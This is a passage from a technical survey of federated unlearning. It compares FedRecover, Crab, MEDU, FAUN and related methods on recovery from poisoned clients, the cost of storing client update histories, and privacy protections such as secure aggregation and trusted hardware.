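Errors in the estimates accumulate, so in some rounds the server has clients compute exact updates.

1. Warm-up covers the first 20 rounds. All remaining clients train, which gives L-BFGS its first measurements.
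2. Periodic correction repeats this in every tenth round afterwards and replaces the old measurements with new ones.
3. Abnormality fixing applies to one client at a time. If any entry in its estimated update exceeds a threshold, the server requests an exact update from that client. The server sets the threshold from the history so that in any round at most one in a million entries of the saved updates exceeds it.
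4. Final tuning uses exact updates in the last five rounds, because the model can be unstable if it ends on an estimate.

Over 2,000 rounds, these settings require 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 exact rounds, not counting abnormality fixing. A client therefore skips about 89% of the rounds that retraining would require, which saves computation and communication.

Cao and colleagues left out one safeguard at a time and measured the test error after an attack.

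| Safeguard left out | Error on MNIST digits | Error on Purchase records |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic correction | 37% | 35% |
| Abnormality fixing | 26% | 14% |
| Final tuning | 9% | 18% |
| None | 7% | 13% |

FedRecover cannot run without warm-up, because L-BFGS needs measurements to start. Periodic correction matters most, as one would expect if the curvature keeps changing. Abnormality fixing catches only unusually large estimates. In the cubic example, it would miss the bad estimate of −1.98 because A's saved update was even larger.

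### The error bound

Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on the distance between the rebuilt model $\hat w_t$ and the retrained model $w_t$:

$$\|\hat w_t - w_t\| \le \left(\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}\right)^t \|\hat w_0 - w_0\| + \frac{1-\left(\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}\right)^t}{1-\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}}\,\eta M .$$

The proof assumes that every client's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction and so has a single lowest point. The loss must also be smooth, with curvature no greater than $L$, and every estimated gradient must be within a distance $M$ of the true one. The theorem covers plain weighted averaging with a step size of at most $1/L$. It also requires the server to have detected every malicious client and turned off abnormality fixing.

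The proof tracks the gap between the two models from round to round. An exact gradient step multiplies the gap by at most $\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}$, and estimation error adds at most $\eta M$. Applying both effects over all rounds gives the formula. After many rounds the first term vanishes and the second approaches a limit, about $2M/\mu$ for small steps. More training does not bring the bound below this limit, and the bound can be loose when the loss is nearly flat.

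If the estimates are perfect, $M = 0$ and only the first term remains, so the rebuilt model converges to the retrained one. If both also start from the same initial model, they agree in every round and replay is exact, as in the A and B example.

The bound does not apply to the neural networks in the experiments, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that its assumptions may fail there. Neural networks are not strongly convex, and the proof assumes a value for $M$ without deriving one. The theory also uses gradients over all of a client's data, whereas the clients in the experiments train on random batches, so the server's measurements reflect both the curvature and the difference between two batches. The bound is also not a certificate of unlearning, because the server adds no noise.

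### Recovery from poisoning on MNIST

The main experiment trained a small network on MNIST for 2,000 rounds with 100 clients, usually 20 of them malicious. The clients' data differed moderately, and each client processed one batch of 32 images per round. Some attacks planted a backdoor. Others, called Trim attacks, used crafted updates to push the model away from the direction honest clients would have moved it. Besides plain averaging, Cao and colleagues tested two rules that limit the effect of extreme updates. One takes the median of each parameter, and the other, the trimmed mean, discards the highest and lowest values before averaging.

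With 40 malicious clients and the trimmed mean, the backdoor worked every time before recovery. FedRecover and retraining both reduced its success rate to 0.01, with a test error of 0.07, and FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work. The saving is close to the 89% that the default settings imply, so the server rarely needed abnormality fixing. The server needed it more often after Trim attacks when the clients' data were less alike, which reduced the saving.

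Replaying the saved updates without correction gave near-random accuracy. In a similar set-up with ten digit classes, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured a 90% error for it in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, against 5 to 7% for retraining. When Cao and colleagues kept the exact rounds but dropped the estimates between them, the error after a Trim attack was 52 to 67%, depending on the averaging rule, compared with 5 to 8% for the full method. The estimates therefore account for most of the model's recovery.

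FedRecover's 88% saving is relative to retraining with one batch per client per round, which is far less local work than federated averaging usually involves. When clients processed 50 batches per round, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but over 30 times as much client computation. An operator whose clients have slow connections and idle processors might therefore do better to retrain.

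### Attacks during the recovery

Malicious clients that the server has failed to detect can send harmful updates in the exact rounds, when the server asks for fresh ones. Cao and colleagues argued that these rounds were too few to matter, and in their tests FedRecover usually matched retraining even with some attackers still present. The undetected clients in those tests repeated the original attack or, in one case, used a stronger version of the backdoor.

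Wang and colleagues designed BadUnlearn, an attack on the recovery itself. Some malicious clients behave honestly during training to avoid detection, then send updates during recovery that are meant to pull the rebuilt model back towards the poisoned one. The table below gives test errors on MNIST, where a Trim attack had damaged the original model and a fifth of the 80 clients in the recovery were attackers. The last column is for one version of UnlearnGuard, Wang and colleagues' defence.

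| Averaging rule | Poisoned model | FedRecover, no new attack | FedRecover under BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard under BadUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 23% | 5% | 24% | 6% |
| Median | 41% | 11% | 39% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean | 20% | 15% | 23% | 6% |

BadUnlearn brought the error back to about the level of the poisoned model. When the original attack was a backdoor and the server used plain averaging, the backdoor still worked 98% of the time after recovery. The test error was only 4%, so a server that checked only overall accuracy would have missed the backdoor.

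UnlearnGuard compares each estimate with the same client's recent saved updates. One version accepts the estimate if it is no further from those updates than those updates are from one another, and otherwise requests an exact update. This test can reject good estimates, because the saved updates come from models that the removed clients influenced. In a ten-round run of the A and B example, A's saved updates settle near −2 while its correct updates shrink towards zero, so the test would reject the correct values.

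The version in the table compares directions. As printed, its test cannot reject anything because it also compares each saved update with itself, which gives the highest possible similarity. If the code follows the formula, the server requests no exact updates after the first few rounds, and this alone would leave attackers little opportunity. Wang and colleagues tested the defence only on MNIST. Their error bound has the same form as FedRecover's.

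### Later alternatives and tests

*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen et al., 2024) reports that FedRecover was unstable, with frequent extreme values in its loss curve. Each recovery round on MNIST took 2.67 seconds, compared with 1.47 for retraining. The test put FedRecover at a disadvantage because training lasted only 40 rounds, and the default safeguards would have clients compute exact updates in 26 of them. Each client also made five local passes per round, while FedRecover's formula treats an update as a single gradient.

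Their own method, Crab, saves only selected rounds and clients. It starts the rebuild from the latest stored model that the malicious clients had affected only slightly, then corrects saved updates as FedEraser does. With half the clients malicious, it raised MNIST accuracy from 46.69% to 88.11%, compared with 93.28% for retraining. Starting from a slightly affected model is reasonable after an attack, but it is poorly suited to a deletion request because some of the client's influence remains.

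Jiang and colleagues call Crab certified, but their proof gives weak support for this. It adds up how far each of the two models can move from a common starting point, which does little to show that they end up close together. That starting point is the partly affected model, so the comparison is not with retraining from scratch.

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on MNIST with 20 clients, six of them malicious. Here too, clients made five local passes per round. After a Trim attack, FedRecover reached 92.7% accuracy in 790 seconds, while retraining reached 97.8% in 406 seconds. FedRecover aims to save client work, so its longer total time in a simulation does not refute its main claim, but its lower accuracy is a real drawback.

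Their alternative, FAUN, starts from the poisoned model and subtracts an average of the malicious clients' last ten updates, which it first adjusts to be as harmful as possible on a small clean dataset. After ten such rounds, the honest clients continue ordinary training. FAUN reached 96.3% in 124 seconds. It needs clean data on the server, and the server has to keep recent updates from every client because it does not know in advance which ones are malicious.

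*PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts FedRecover to networks without a central server. Clients split each saved update into secret shares, which reveal the update only when enough are combined. The clients jointly reconstruct the direction of each recovery step.

Most of these tests involve attackers, whose influence is harmful and easy to see. In *EASE*, Ding, Wu and Huang (2026) removed an ordinary client from a federation that was fine-tuning CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with captions. Recall below is the share of queries for which the model ranked the correct match first.

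| Method | Recall on the removed client's data | Recall on the remaining data | Membership inference score | Traffic (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.1% | 90.7% | 16.7 | 262.5 |
| FedEraser | 69.8% | 85.1% | 48.9 | 262.5 |
| FedRecover | 57.9% | 73.6% | 47.2 | 47.2 |

FedRecover cut traffic by 82%, but its model still recognised most of the removed client's pairs and did much worse than the retrained model on the other clients' pairs. The retrained model's recall of 0.1% is surprisingly low, since CLIP can match many images and captions before any fine-tuning, so the recall figures may exaggerate how much influence remained. However, the membership inference scores also suggest that influence remained, since FedRecover's score was far closer to FedEraser's than to the retrained model's.

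## What the stored history costs and how it has been reduced

The 200 GB that FedRecover needed came from small networks and 100 clients. To work out the cost for other federations, suppose $K$ clients take part in each of $T$ rounds, the model has $d$ parameters, and each parameter takes up $b$ bytes. A server that saves every client update and every shared model needs

$$S = K\,T\,d\,b + T\,d\,b$$

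bytes. The first term covers the client updates and the second covers the shared models. With 20 clients per round, the shared models add only 5%. Under plain averaging, the server could recompute them from the initial model and the updates. Saving them still has an advantage, because the server can then delete a departed client's updates and keep the old models that FedRecover needs for its corrections.

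The formula roughly matches the one measured figure. In the shopping-records experiment by Cao and colleagues, 100 clients trained a network of about 718,000 parameters for 1,000 rounds. At four bytes per parameter, the updates come to about 290 GB. This exceeds the 200 GB maximum they report, so they may have used a more compact number format or saved only part of the history.

### Three federations

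Cao and colleagues also estimate that the server would need roughly 100 TB to store the updates if a million clients each took part in 100 rounds on average to train ResNet-20, a small image network. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 parameters, so one update takes about 1.1 MB, and the server would hold 100 million of them.

Training a large language model requires a similar amount of storage even with very few clients. If 20 organisations train a model of 7 billion parameters for 100 rounds, and the server stores each parameter in two bytes, each update is 14 GB and the 2,000 updates take up 28 TB. Storing the shared model from each round adds another 1.4 TB.

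The same organisations could freeze the large model and train only an adapter, a small set of added parameters that adjusts the model's behaviour. With 10 million adapter parameters, each update is 20 MB and all the updates total 40 GB. Training never changes the frozen part, so only the adapter would need to change in a later removal.

| Federation | One update | All client updates | Time for one disk to read them | Upload per client to retrain |
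|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million clients, ResNet-20 | 1.1 MB | 100 TB | 4.6 days | 110 MB |
| 20 organisations, whole 7-billion-parameter model | 14 GB | 28 TB | 31 hours | 1.4 TB |
| 20 organisations, adapter only | 20 MB | 40 GB | 3 minutes | 2 GB |

The reading times assume a hard disk that reads 250 MB per second.

Retraining needs no stored history. Jiang and colleagues list it as using as much storage as FedRecover, but this is probably a mistake. *Efficient Federated Unlearning with Adaptive Differential Privacy Preservation* (2024) lists the storage for retraining as zero.

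The server saves the updates that clients uploaded during training, so the store is about as large as the uploads of one full retraining. Keeping it makes sense when the server can store those updates more easily than the clients can produce them again. With a million phones, uploading 110 MB would take each phone under two minutes in total at the 1 MB per second that McMahan and colleagues expected. It is harder to find every phone idle, charging and on Wi-Fi another 100 times, when many owners will have replaced the phone or deleted the app. A company with its own data centre can afford to store 100 TB, which costs $2,000 a month, or 2.4 cents per phone per year, at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month.

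Storage costs least when a few organisations train a small model or an adapter, because the whole history fits on an ordinary disk. But retraining is also cheap then, provided the organisations are still available. For a whole 7-billion-parameter model, storing the 28 TB would cost $560 a month at the same price, which is probably much less than the cost of training the model again at 20 sites.

The operator pays for the store whether or not anyone leaves, but pays for retraining only when someone does. If $p$ is the monthly price per byte, $r$ the number of removal runs per month, $R$ the cost of retraining and $F$ the cost of replay, the store pays for itself when

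$$p\,S < r\,(R - F).$$

With one removal a year, the 28 TB store pays off only if replay saves more than $6,720 compared with retraining.

### Reading, keeping and reusing the store

The price of disk space doesn't include the time needed to move the data. In the 7-billion-parameter case, each training round brings in 280 GB, which takes one disk about 19 minutes to write. To remove a client, FedRecover has to read the saved updates of every remaining client. Reading from several disks in parallel is faster, but a server with five 20 TB disks would still need about 22 hours to read 100 TB.

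Reading the stored history probably takes longer than the arithmetic. To estimate each update, the algorithm printed by Cao and colleagues multiplies a few long vectors together and inverts one tiny matrix, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. They say it grows with the square of that number, which would make the method impractical for large models.

The operator must also decide how long to keep the history. A client can ask to leave at any time while the model is in use, and if the history has been deleted, the operator has to retrain or use a method that doesn't need it. Each new model needs its own store, which keeps growing for as long as the model is trained. If the 20 organisations trained a new 7-billion-parameter model every three months and kept each in service for two years, they would hold eight stores at once, totalling 224 TB.

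Repeated requests add to the remaining clients' work. If 1% of a million clients leave each year, the server receives about 27 requests a day. With FedRecover's default settings, each replay requires every remaining client to do about 11% of its original rounds, so nine daily replays would take as much work as a full retraining. The operator therefore has to collect requests and handle them together, perhaps once a month, and the departed clients' influence stays in the model until then.

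After a removal, the server can keep the original history for the next request or replace it with the history of the rebuild. If it keeps the original, errors from one removal do not carry over into the next. But as more clients leave, the rebuilt model moves further from the saved ones, and FedRecover has to estimate updates across a wider gap. If it replaces the original, the gap starts small again, but most of the new records are estimates, so errors can build up from one removal to the next.

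### Saving fewer rounds and clients

FedEraser reduces storage by saving client updates only every $\Delta t$-th round, regardless of what happened in the others. Crab, the recovery method from Jiang and colleagues, is designed to select the rounds and clients that matter most.

During training, the Crab server keeps all recent models and updates in a temporary buffer. Once the model's loss has fallen by 10%, the server selects which ones to keep and empties the buffer.

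1. It measures how much the model's predictions changed in each round, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It keeps the 60% of rounds with the largest changes.
2. In each of those rounds, it compares the direction of every client's update with the direction of the combined update. It keeps the 70% of clients whose updates agree best.

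The server therefore saves 60% × 70% = 42% of the client updates, which would cut the 28 TB store to about 12 TB.

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, Crab's loss curve came close to that of a version of FedEraser that saved every round, from about the twentieth round of recovery. Discarding 58% of the updates therefore did little harm. The tests do not establish that choosing updates carefully works better than skipping rounds at regular intervals, because they did not compare the two methods at equal storage. FedEraser with $\Delta t = 3$ would save only 33% of the updates, compared with Crab's 42%.

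Crab was tested with different shares of rounds and clients kept. With 30% of rounds, the recovered model was the least accurate, and the backdoor worked almost 15% of the time. A model without the backdoor would score about 10%, because a tenth of the images truly belong to the attacker's chosen class. With 60% of rounds, accuracy reached 78.5%. Raising the share of clients to 80% lowered accuracy slightly, which is odd if every extra update helps, so the differences may be partly noise. The smaller store may not be the only cause of Crab's accuracy loss on MNIST, because the rebuild also starts from a partly affected model.

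The selection rule has practical problems. Jiang and colleagues define the change in predictions over the full training set, which the server in federated learning does not have. The server would need a public dataset or extra work from the clients to compute it. The buffer also empties only when the loss falls by another 10%. When training levels off, the loss may never fall that far, and the server would have to keep every new update in the buffer.

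Choosing which updates to save by how closely clients agree works poorly when many clients are malicious. With 20 clients, Crab saves 14 updates per round. If ten clients are attackers and they dominate the combined update, the server may save all ten of their updates and only four honest ones. Crab also treats a client as having had no effect on the model in any round where its update wasn't saved. But a low agreement score means only that the client's update pointed in a different direction from the others, and an update from a hospital with unusual patients may do that while still changing the model a great deal. If that hospital later asks to leave, the stored history understates its influence.

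The storage formula for FedADP, the method in *Efficient Federated Unlearning with Adaptive Differential Privacy Preservation*, also multiplies the full store by two fractions below one. The formula alone doesn't show how large the saving is, since the fractions could be close to one or close to zero. The paper reports accuracy of around 90% on MNIST and over 80% on AG News, a collection of news articles.

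Both methods have to choose before anyone knows which client will leave. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal* (2024) selects the rounds in which the departing client mattered most after a removal request arrives, so the choice can suit that client. This shortens the rebuild but doesn't reduce storage, because the servers have to keep every client's updates and every shared model until the request arrives.

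More recent work has not always reduced the stored history either. *Dual-Phase Federated Deep Unlearning via Weight-Aware Rollback and Reconstruction* (2025) compares the departing client's change to each parameter with the other clients' change, and returns the parameter to its earlier value where the departing client's change is relatively large. It uses the saved shared models and the departing client's updates from every round. Since any client might leave, the server has to save every client's updates.

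### Saving part of each update

A server can also store only the largest entries of each update. It then has to record which entries it kept, so storage shrinks by less than the share of entries dropped. If it keeps 10% of the entries at four bytes each and marks their positions with one bit per parameter, the stored update is 13% of its original size. With two-byte numbers it is 16%, because the position marks take up relatively more space.

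Discarding small entries is risky because small changes can add up. If a parameter moves by 0.01 in the same direction in each of 100 rounds, it moves by 1 in total. A rule that keeps only large entries would discard all of these changes but might keep a single change of 0.5 in another parameter.

In their survey, Liu, Jiang and colleagues list Fast-FedUL with Crab among the methods that store only important gradients. *Fast-FedUL* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents the method as needing no training after an unlearning request and resisting the skew that forward coupling causes. *Fast Federated Unlearning in Skew Environments* (2025), a later report on the method, describes it as directly reversing the removed client's influence on the shared model. The remaining clients therefore have no work to do, but the method depends on what the server chose to keep because, unlike FedEraser,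 it cannot make up for missing detail with fresh training.

After the first round, FedEraser uses only the length of each saved update, which is a single number, so the server could compute that number when the update arrives and then discard the update. For 20 clients and 100 rounds, the lengths would take up 8 kB, compared with 28 TB for the full updates of the 7-billion-parameter model. The server would also need the first round's updates in full, another 280 GB, unless the clients repeated that round. An implementation that rescales each layer separately would need one number per layer for each update, which is still very little storage.

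FedEraser's speed-up comes from skipping rounds and training for fewer passes, so it does not depend on the saved updates. Crab's rebuild also uses only the lengths of the saved updates, but Crab needs the updates themselves to decide how far to roll back. FedRecover uses every entry of every saved update, so a smaller store makes the starting point for each estimate less accurate.

### Saving less precise numbers

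*Memory-Efficient Distributed Unlearning* (Lang, Helvits and Shlezinger, 2025) presents MEDU, a method that reduces the precision of the saved values. MEDU compresses each round's updates in three steps.

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and saves only their updates. During the rebuild, it averages over the clients it saved.
2. It divides each update into small groups of parameters. If a group has barely changed since the last time the server saved that client, the server records a one-bit flag and reuses the old values.
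3. It rounds the remaining values to a coarse grid, after adding a small random number to each.

The random number makes the rounding errors average out. Plain rounding to whole numbers turns 0.3 into 0 every time, and the error grows with every training round. If the server first adds a random number between −0.5 and 0.5, the result is 1 about 30% of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.3. The server subtracts the same random number when it reads the value back. It can regenerate all of these numbers from one saved seed, so they take up almost no space.

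If the server saves $\bar U$ of $U$ clients per round, groups the parameters in blocks of $L$, and uses a grid with $|\mathcal P|$ points, the store shrinks to at most

$$\frac{\bar U}{U}\cdot\frac{1+\log_2|\mathcal P|}{L\,b'}$$

of its original size, where $b'$ is the original number of bits per parameter. For example, saving 15 of 25 clients and rounding each value to four bits gives 0.6 × 5/64, or about 4.7%, of a store that uses 64 bits per parameter.

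Lang and colleagues report stores up to 32 times smaller, but they measure this against 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than neural networks usually need. The saving falls to 16 times against the ordinary 32-bit format and 8 times against the 16-bit format in the 7-billion-parameter example, where it would cut 28 TB to 3.5 TB. Their example of an unmanageable store is over a terabit, for 16 clients training MobileNetV2, a compact image network, for 300 rounds. That is only about 127 GB, and saving 32-bit numbers would halve it with no special method.

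Lang and colleagues tested MEDU with 25 clients, 30 rounds and non-IID data. One client planted a backdoor by labelling some 7s as 1s in MNIST, or some aeroplanes as trucks in CIFAR-10. On MNIST, every compressed version brought the backdoor's success rate to zero. Accuracy matched the uncompressed version as long as MEDU kept more than about 40% of the store, and fell gradually when it kept less. On CIFAR-10, MEDU shrank the store more than tenfold and sometimes gave a more accurate model than the uncompressed version.

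A compressed record can give better results than the full one only if the full one gives poor results. MEDU rebuilds the model by naive replay, without correcting for forward coupling. Even without compression, the rebuilt model was about 11% less accurate than a retrained one on MNIST and over 20% less accurate on CIFAR-10. This is partly why compression reduced accuracy so little.

Extra training afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy. With five clients, a CIFAR-10 model rebuilt from 4.9% of the store reached 49.13% accuracy after one extra round and 67.02% after ten. A model rebuilt from 2% of the store went from 49.23% to 66.95%. Retraining reached 69.46%. Since the two stores led to almost the same result, the extra training may account for most of the final accuracy. Lang and colleagues do not report ten rounds of the same training from the initial model with no store, which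 would help test this.

They also prove that the gap between their rebuilt model and the retrained one stays bounded however long training lasts, provided the step size shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. The proof assumes that each client's gradient approaches zero as training goes on, which fails when the clients' optimal models differ. In the two-client example, the shared model settles near 6, but A's updates still push it down towards 2. Shrinking steps would make each of A's updates smaller, but their sum would keep growing without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The guarantee therefore does not cover non-IID clients like A and B, for whom forward coupling does the most damage.

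Rounding may also harm methods that correct the saved updates more than it harms naive replay. In the two-client example, suppose the server rounds A's saved updates of 1, −0.5 and −1.25 to whole numbers, giving 1, −1 and −1. Naive replay then ends at −1, which is 0.25 away from its unrounded result. FedRecover's correction uses the saved values both as a starting point and to measure the slope. With A's fresh update of 0.5 in round 2, the server measures a slope of −0.75, when the true slope is −0.5. In round 3 it estimates −1 + 2.25 = 1.25, but A would have sent 0.25. The rebuild ends at 2.75, which is 1 above the correct 1.75. The rounding error grows because the server divides by the distance between two models, and the smaller that distance, the larger the effect. Lang and colleagues did not test MEDU with corrected replay.

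The most extreme version of this approach saves only the sign of each entry, which takes one bit and would cut the 28 TB store to 1.75 TB. Some federated training methods already have clients send only signs, to reduce traffic. The signs show which way each parameter moved but not the relative sizes of the changes. If an update changes one parameter by 0.9 and another by 0.1, a server that saved only the signs and the update's overall length would rebuild both changes as 0.64, so the second parameter would move more than six times as far as it should. If the entries of an update follow a bell curve, the rebuilt version points about 37 degrees away from the true direction. This error does not average out over rounds, because small entries come back too large every time. Adding random numbers before taking the signs would remove the bias but make each update noisier.

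### Coding the store across shards

The server can also move the stored history to the clients. *Scalable Federated Unlearning via Isolated and Coded Sharding* (2024) divides the clients into shards that train separately, so a client's departure affects only part of the model. Each client stores a coded mixture of the intermediate models from several shards, instead of the server saving them all as it normally would.

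Codes of this kind let the server rebuild the records even if some clients have left. Suppose shard 1's record is the number 3 and shard 2's is 5. The straight line through the points (1, 3) and (2, 5) is $y = 1 + 2x$. The server gives three clients the line's values at $x = 3$, 4 and 5, which are 7, 9 and 11. Any two of these values determine the line, so the server can recover both records after losing any one client. With more shards, the line becomes a curve, and the number of values needed equals the number of shards. The server repeats the calculation for every parameter.

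The paper describes the coded parameters as much smaller than the uncoded ones, but this is true only of one coded piece compared with the whole uncoded store. With 20 clients in four shards, each piece is a quarter of the size of the original store, so the 20 pieces together are five times as large as the original. In the 7-billion-parameter example, each organisation would hold 7 TB, or 10 GB with adapters.

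Ng and colleagues describe server storage as a trade for less communication. Coded storage partly reverses that trade, because the server stores less but clients must upload more when a record is rebuilt. To rebuild the record of even one shard, the server needs a piece from each of four clients. With a plain code like the one above, those clients upload 4 × 7 TB, or the full 28 TB. Retraining the affected shard from scratch would take at most 7 TB of uploads, because only its own five clients take part. Coded storage therefore suits clients that have spare disk space and good connections but cannot easily train again.

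## Who may see the saved updates

Storing client updates saves the clients work, but it also gathers a detailed record of each client's updates on one machine. Google has worked to avoid holding such a record for its keyboard, Gboard, which is the best-documented large deployment of federated learning.

### How Gboard handles updates

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes Gboard's system as of June 2023. In each round, hundreds to thousands of phones train on what their owners have typed and upload their updates, which the server averages immediately. Google's service does not log individual updates or give anyone access to them. Before averaging, it also discards the network address and credentials attached to each upload. Engineers see only the averaged model after each round.

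Replay would therefore need two things that Gboard does not keep: the updates and a record of which phone sent each one.

In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than twenty language models for the Gboard keyboard. Each round typically used 6,500 phones, from populations they estimate at 0.8 to 16.6 million. They add noise to the combined updates, which limits how much the finished model can depend on any one phone, whether or not its owner asks to leave. For two of the models they also used secure aggregation, which prevents the server from seeing individual updates.

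### Secure aggregation with three clients

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) builds the protocol from random masks that cancel when the server adds the uploads. Suppose three clients hold the numbers 4, 7 and 2, and everyone keeps only the last two digits of any result.

1. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. Clients 1 and 2 pick 31, clients 1 and 3 pick 58, and clients 2 and 3 pick 90.
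2. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the secret number to its own value and the other client subtracts it.
3. The clients send the results to the server, which adds them up.

| Client | Own value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +31 + 58 | 93 |
| 2 | 7 | −31 + 90 | 66 |
| 3 | 2 | −58 − 90 | 54 |

The three numbers add up to 213, so the server gets 13, which is the sum of 4, 7 and 2. Each number on its own looks random. Real clients mask every parameter this way. Each pair of clients only has to agree on a short seed, from which both generate the same long series of random numbers.

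Phones often lose their connection. If client 3 disappears before sending, the server is left with 59, which still contains the masks 58 and 90. Each client therefore splits the key to its masks into shares beforehand and gives them to the others. In the three-client case in *LightSecAgg* (2021), any two of the three shares can rebuild a secret. The server collects the shares for client 3, removes its masks and gets 11, the sum for clients 1 and 2.

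If client 3 was only slow, its 54 arrives after the server has learned the masks, so the server can work out the 2. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with a second mask that each client chooses alone and also splits into shares. For any client, the others will help the server remove one kind of mask but never both. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients. With about a thousand clients and a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking.

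### Why sums are not enough for replay

FedEraser needs the length of each client's saved update, and FedRecover needs the whole update. A server that uses secure aggregation has neither.

In the two-client example, the server would see only the sums of A's and B's updates, which are 6, 3 and 1.5. It would see the same sums if A's data favoured 10 and B's favoured 2. Removing B should give 1.75 in the first case and 8.75 in the second, so no method that uses only the sums can be right in both. Liu and colleagues write in their survey that hiding the updates greatly weakens existing unlearning algorithms, because the server loses access to the departing client's gradients.

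FedEraser could be adapted to use secure aggregation, since the server needs only the weighted sum of the updates. Each client would store the lengths of its own past updates and rescale its new update before sending it. The first saved round would have to be repeated, and a client that lost its stored lengths could not take part properly. FedRecover could not be adapted this way, because it is meant to avoid involving the clients.

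Stored sums can also expose the client that leaves. Suppose the server keeps the first-round sum of 6 and, after B leaves, retrains on A alone from the same initial model. A sends 1, and subtracting it from 6 gives 5, exactly B's first update, which secure aggregation had hidden. If clients train on random batches, the difference only approximates B's update. The operator can avoid the problem by deleting the old sums or by starting the retraining from a new random model. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) studies a related attack that infers properties of single clients even though the server sees only sums.

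### What a saved update reveals

A keyboard model usually has some parameters that each belong to a single word and change only if the user typed it. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that the non-zero entries of a phone's update would therefore reveal which words its owner had recently typed. *Two Models are Better than One* (2022) attacked Gboard's next-word model by comparing the model a phone receives with the one it sends back, and argued that federated learning does not keep the typed text private.

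Sometimes an update reveals the training data exactly. Suppose the first layer of a network computes $z = Wx + b$ from an input $x$, and a client trains on one record. Let $\delta_i$ be the rate at which the loss changes with $z_i$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i} = \delta_i ,$$

and dividing the first by the second gives $x_j$. For example, if the gradients for the weights are −0.1 and −0.45 and the gradient for $b$ is −0.5, the record was (0.2, 0.9). The step size does not matter, because it cancels in the division.

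With several records in a batch, the division gives only a weighted mixture of them. An attacker can instead start from random data and adjust it until its gradient matches the saved one. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that an attacker with one client's model and the global model can recover images pixel by pixel and text word by word. Large batches and many local training steps make this harder.

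FedRecover's store is especially useful to an attacker because it links every update to the model it was computed from. In the two-client example, A's update was 1 when the shared model was at 0 and −0.5 when it was at 3. An attacker can draw a straight line through these two points and see that it crosses zero at 2, the value that best fits A's data.

Cao and colleagues argue that storing the history adds no risk if an attacker takes over the server before training, because the attacker sees every update as it arrives anyway. They acknowledge that storing it may add risk if the breach comes after training, and leave this to future work.

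The first half of this answer holds only without secure aggregation. With secure aggregation, an intruder watching the server would see only masked updates, so giving up the masks to build a store adds risk. The second half covers a much longer period, because the history must be kept after training ends. An intruder who arrives halfway through training also gains from the store, because it contains updates from earlier rounds.

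### Hiding the history from the server

*Guaranteeing Data Privacy in Federated Unlearning with Dynamic User Participation* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the clients into groups that each train a separate model. The groups use secure aggregation, so the server sees only the sum of each group's updates. The groups' models vote on each prediction. When a client leaves, only its group retrains, so the server needs no individual updates.

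Every departure weakens the group's protection, however. Enough members have to remain to rebuild lost masks, and they have to stay linked through shared masks, or the server could learn the sums of small subgroups. Liu and colleagues therefore limit the number of removals. For $N$ clients in groups of $k$, with a security parameter $\sigma$, their limit for requests handled one at a time is

$$\tau \le \sqrt{\frac{N^3 \sigma \ln 2}{2k^3}} .$$

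This formula cannot be right for large federations. With a million clients, groups of 100 and $\sigma = 40$, it allows about 3.7 million removals, more than there are clients. It also omits how many members a group can spare. If each group can lose 20 members, the 10,000 groups can lose at most 200,000 in total, and one group will probably reach its limit much sooner because departures are not spread evenly.

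In *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), a departing client encrypts the total of its past contributions, and the server subtracts it without decrypting it. The server needs no readable history, but the subtraction leaves the error from forward coupling, as does the unencrypted subtraction by Wu and colleagues. *EFU* (2025) encrypts ordinary and unlearning updates in the same way, so the server cannot detect a removal or skip it. The departing client has to compute the unlearning update itself.

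*Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal* keeps a full history of client updates but splits it between two servers that can use it only by computing together. This protects the clients as long as the two operators do not collude.

**Trusted hardware.** A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer. The machine's owner cannot read its contents, and it can prove to outsiders which program it is running. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) proposed that phones encrypt their uploads so that only programs the phones had approved in advance could read them. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has since put this into production for Gboard.

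Phones in the new system upload encrypted training data once instead of sending updates in every round, and all training happens inside the sealed hardware. For a Japanese language model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and then trained for 3,000 rounds. The decryption keys expire, and in an example from Daly and colleagues they do so after 30 days.

In principle, this makes client-level removal much easier, because until the keys expire the operator could retrain without one phone's upload and without contacting any other phone. But a program for this would have to be on the approved list before the phones uploaded anything. An English model took three weeks to train, so a second run of that length would not finish before 30-day keys expired. Once the keys expire, retraining requires new uploads. A second run would also release a second set of results from the same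 data, which gives an observer more information about the people in it. Daly and colleagues also note that current hardware of this kind has known security limitations.

**Noise on each update.** FedADP, the method in *Efficient Federated Unlearning with Adaptive Differential Privacy Preservation*, assumes that the server itself may be curious about the store. Each client shortens its update to a maximum length $S$ and adds random noise before sending it. The usual formula for the standard deviation of the noise on each parameter is

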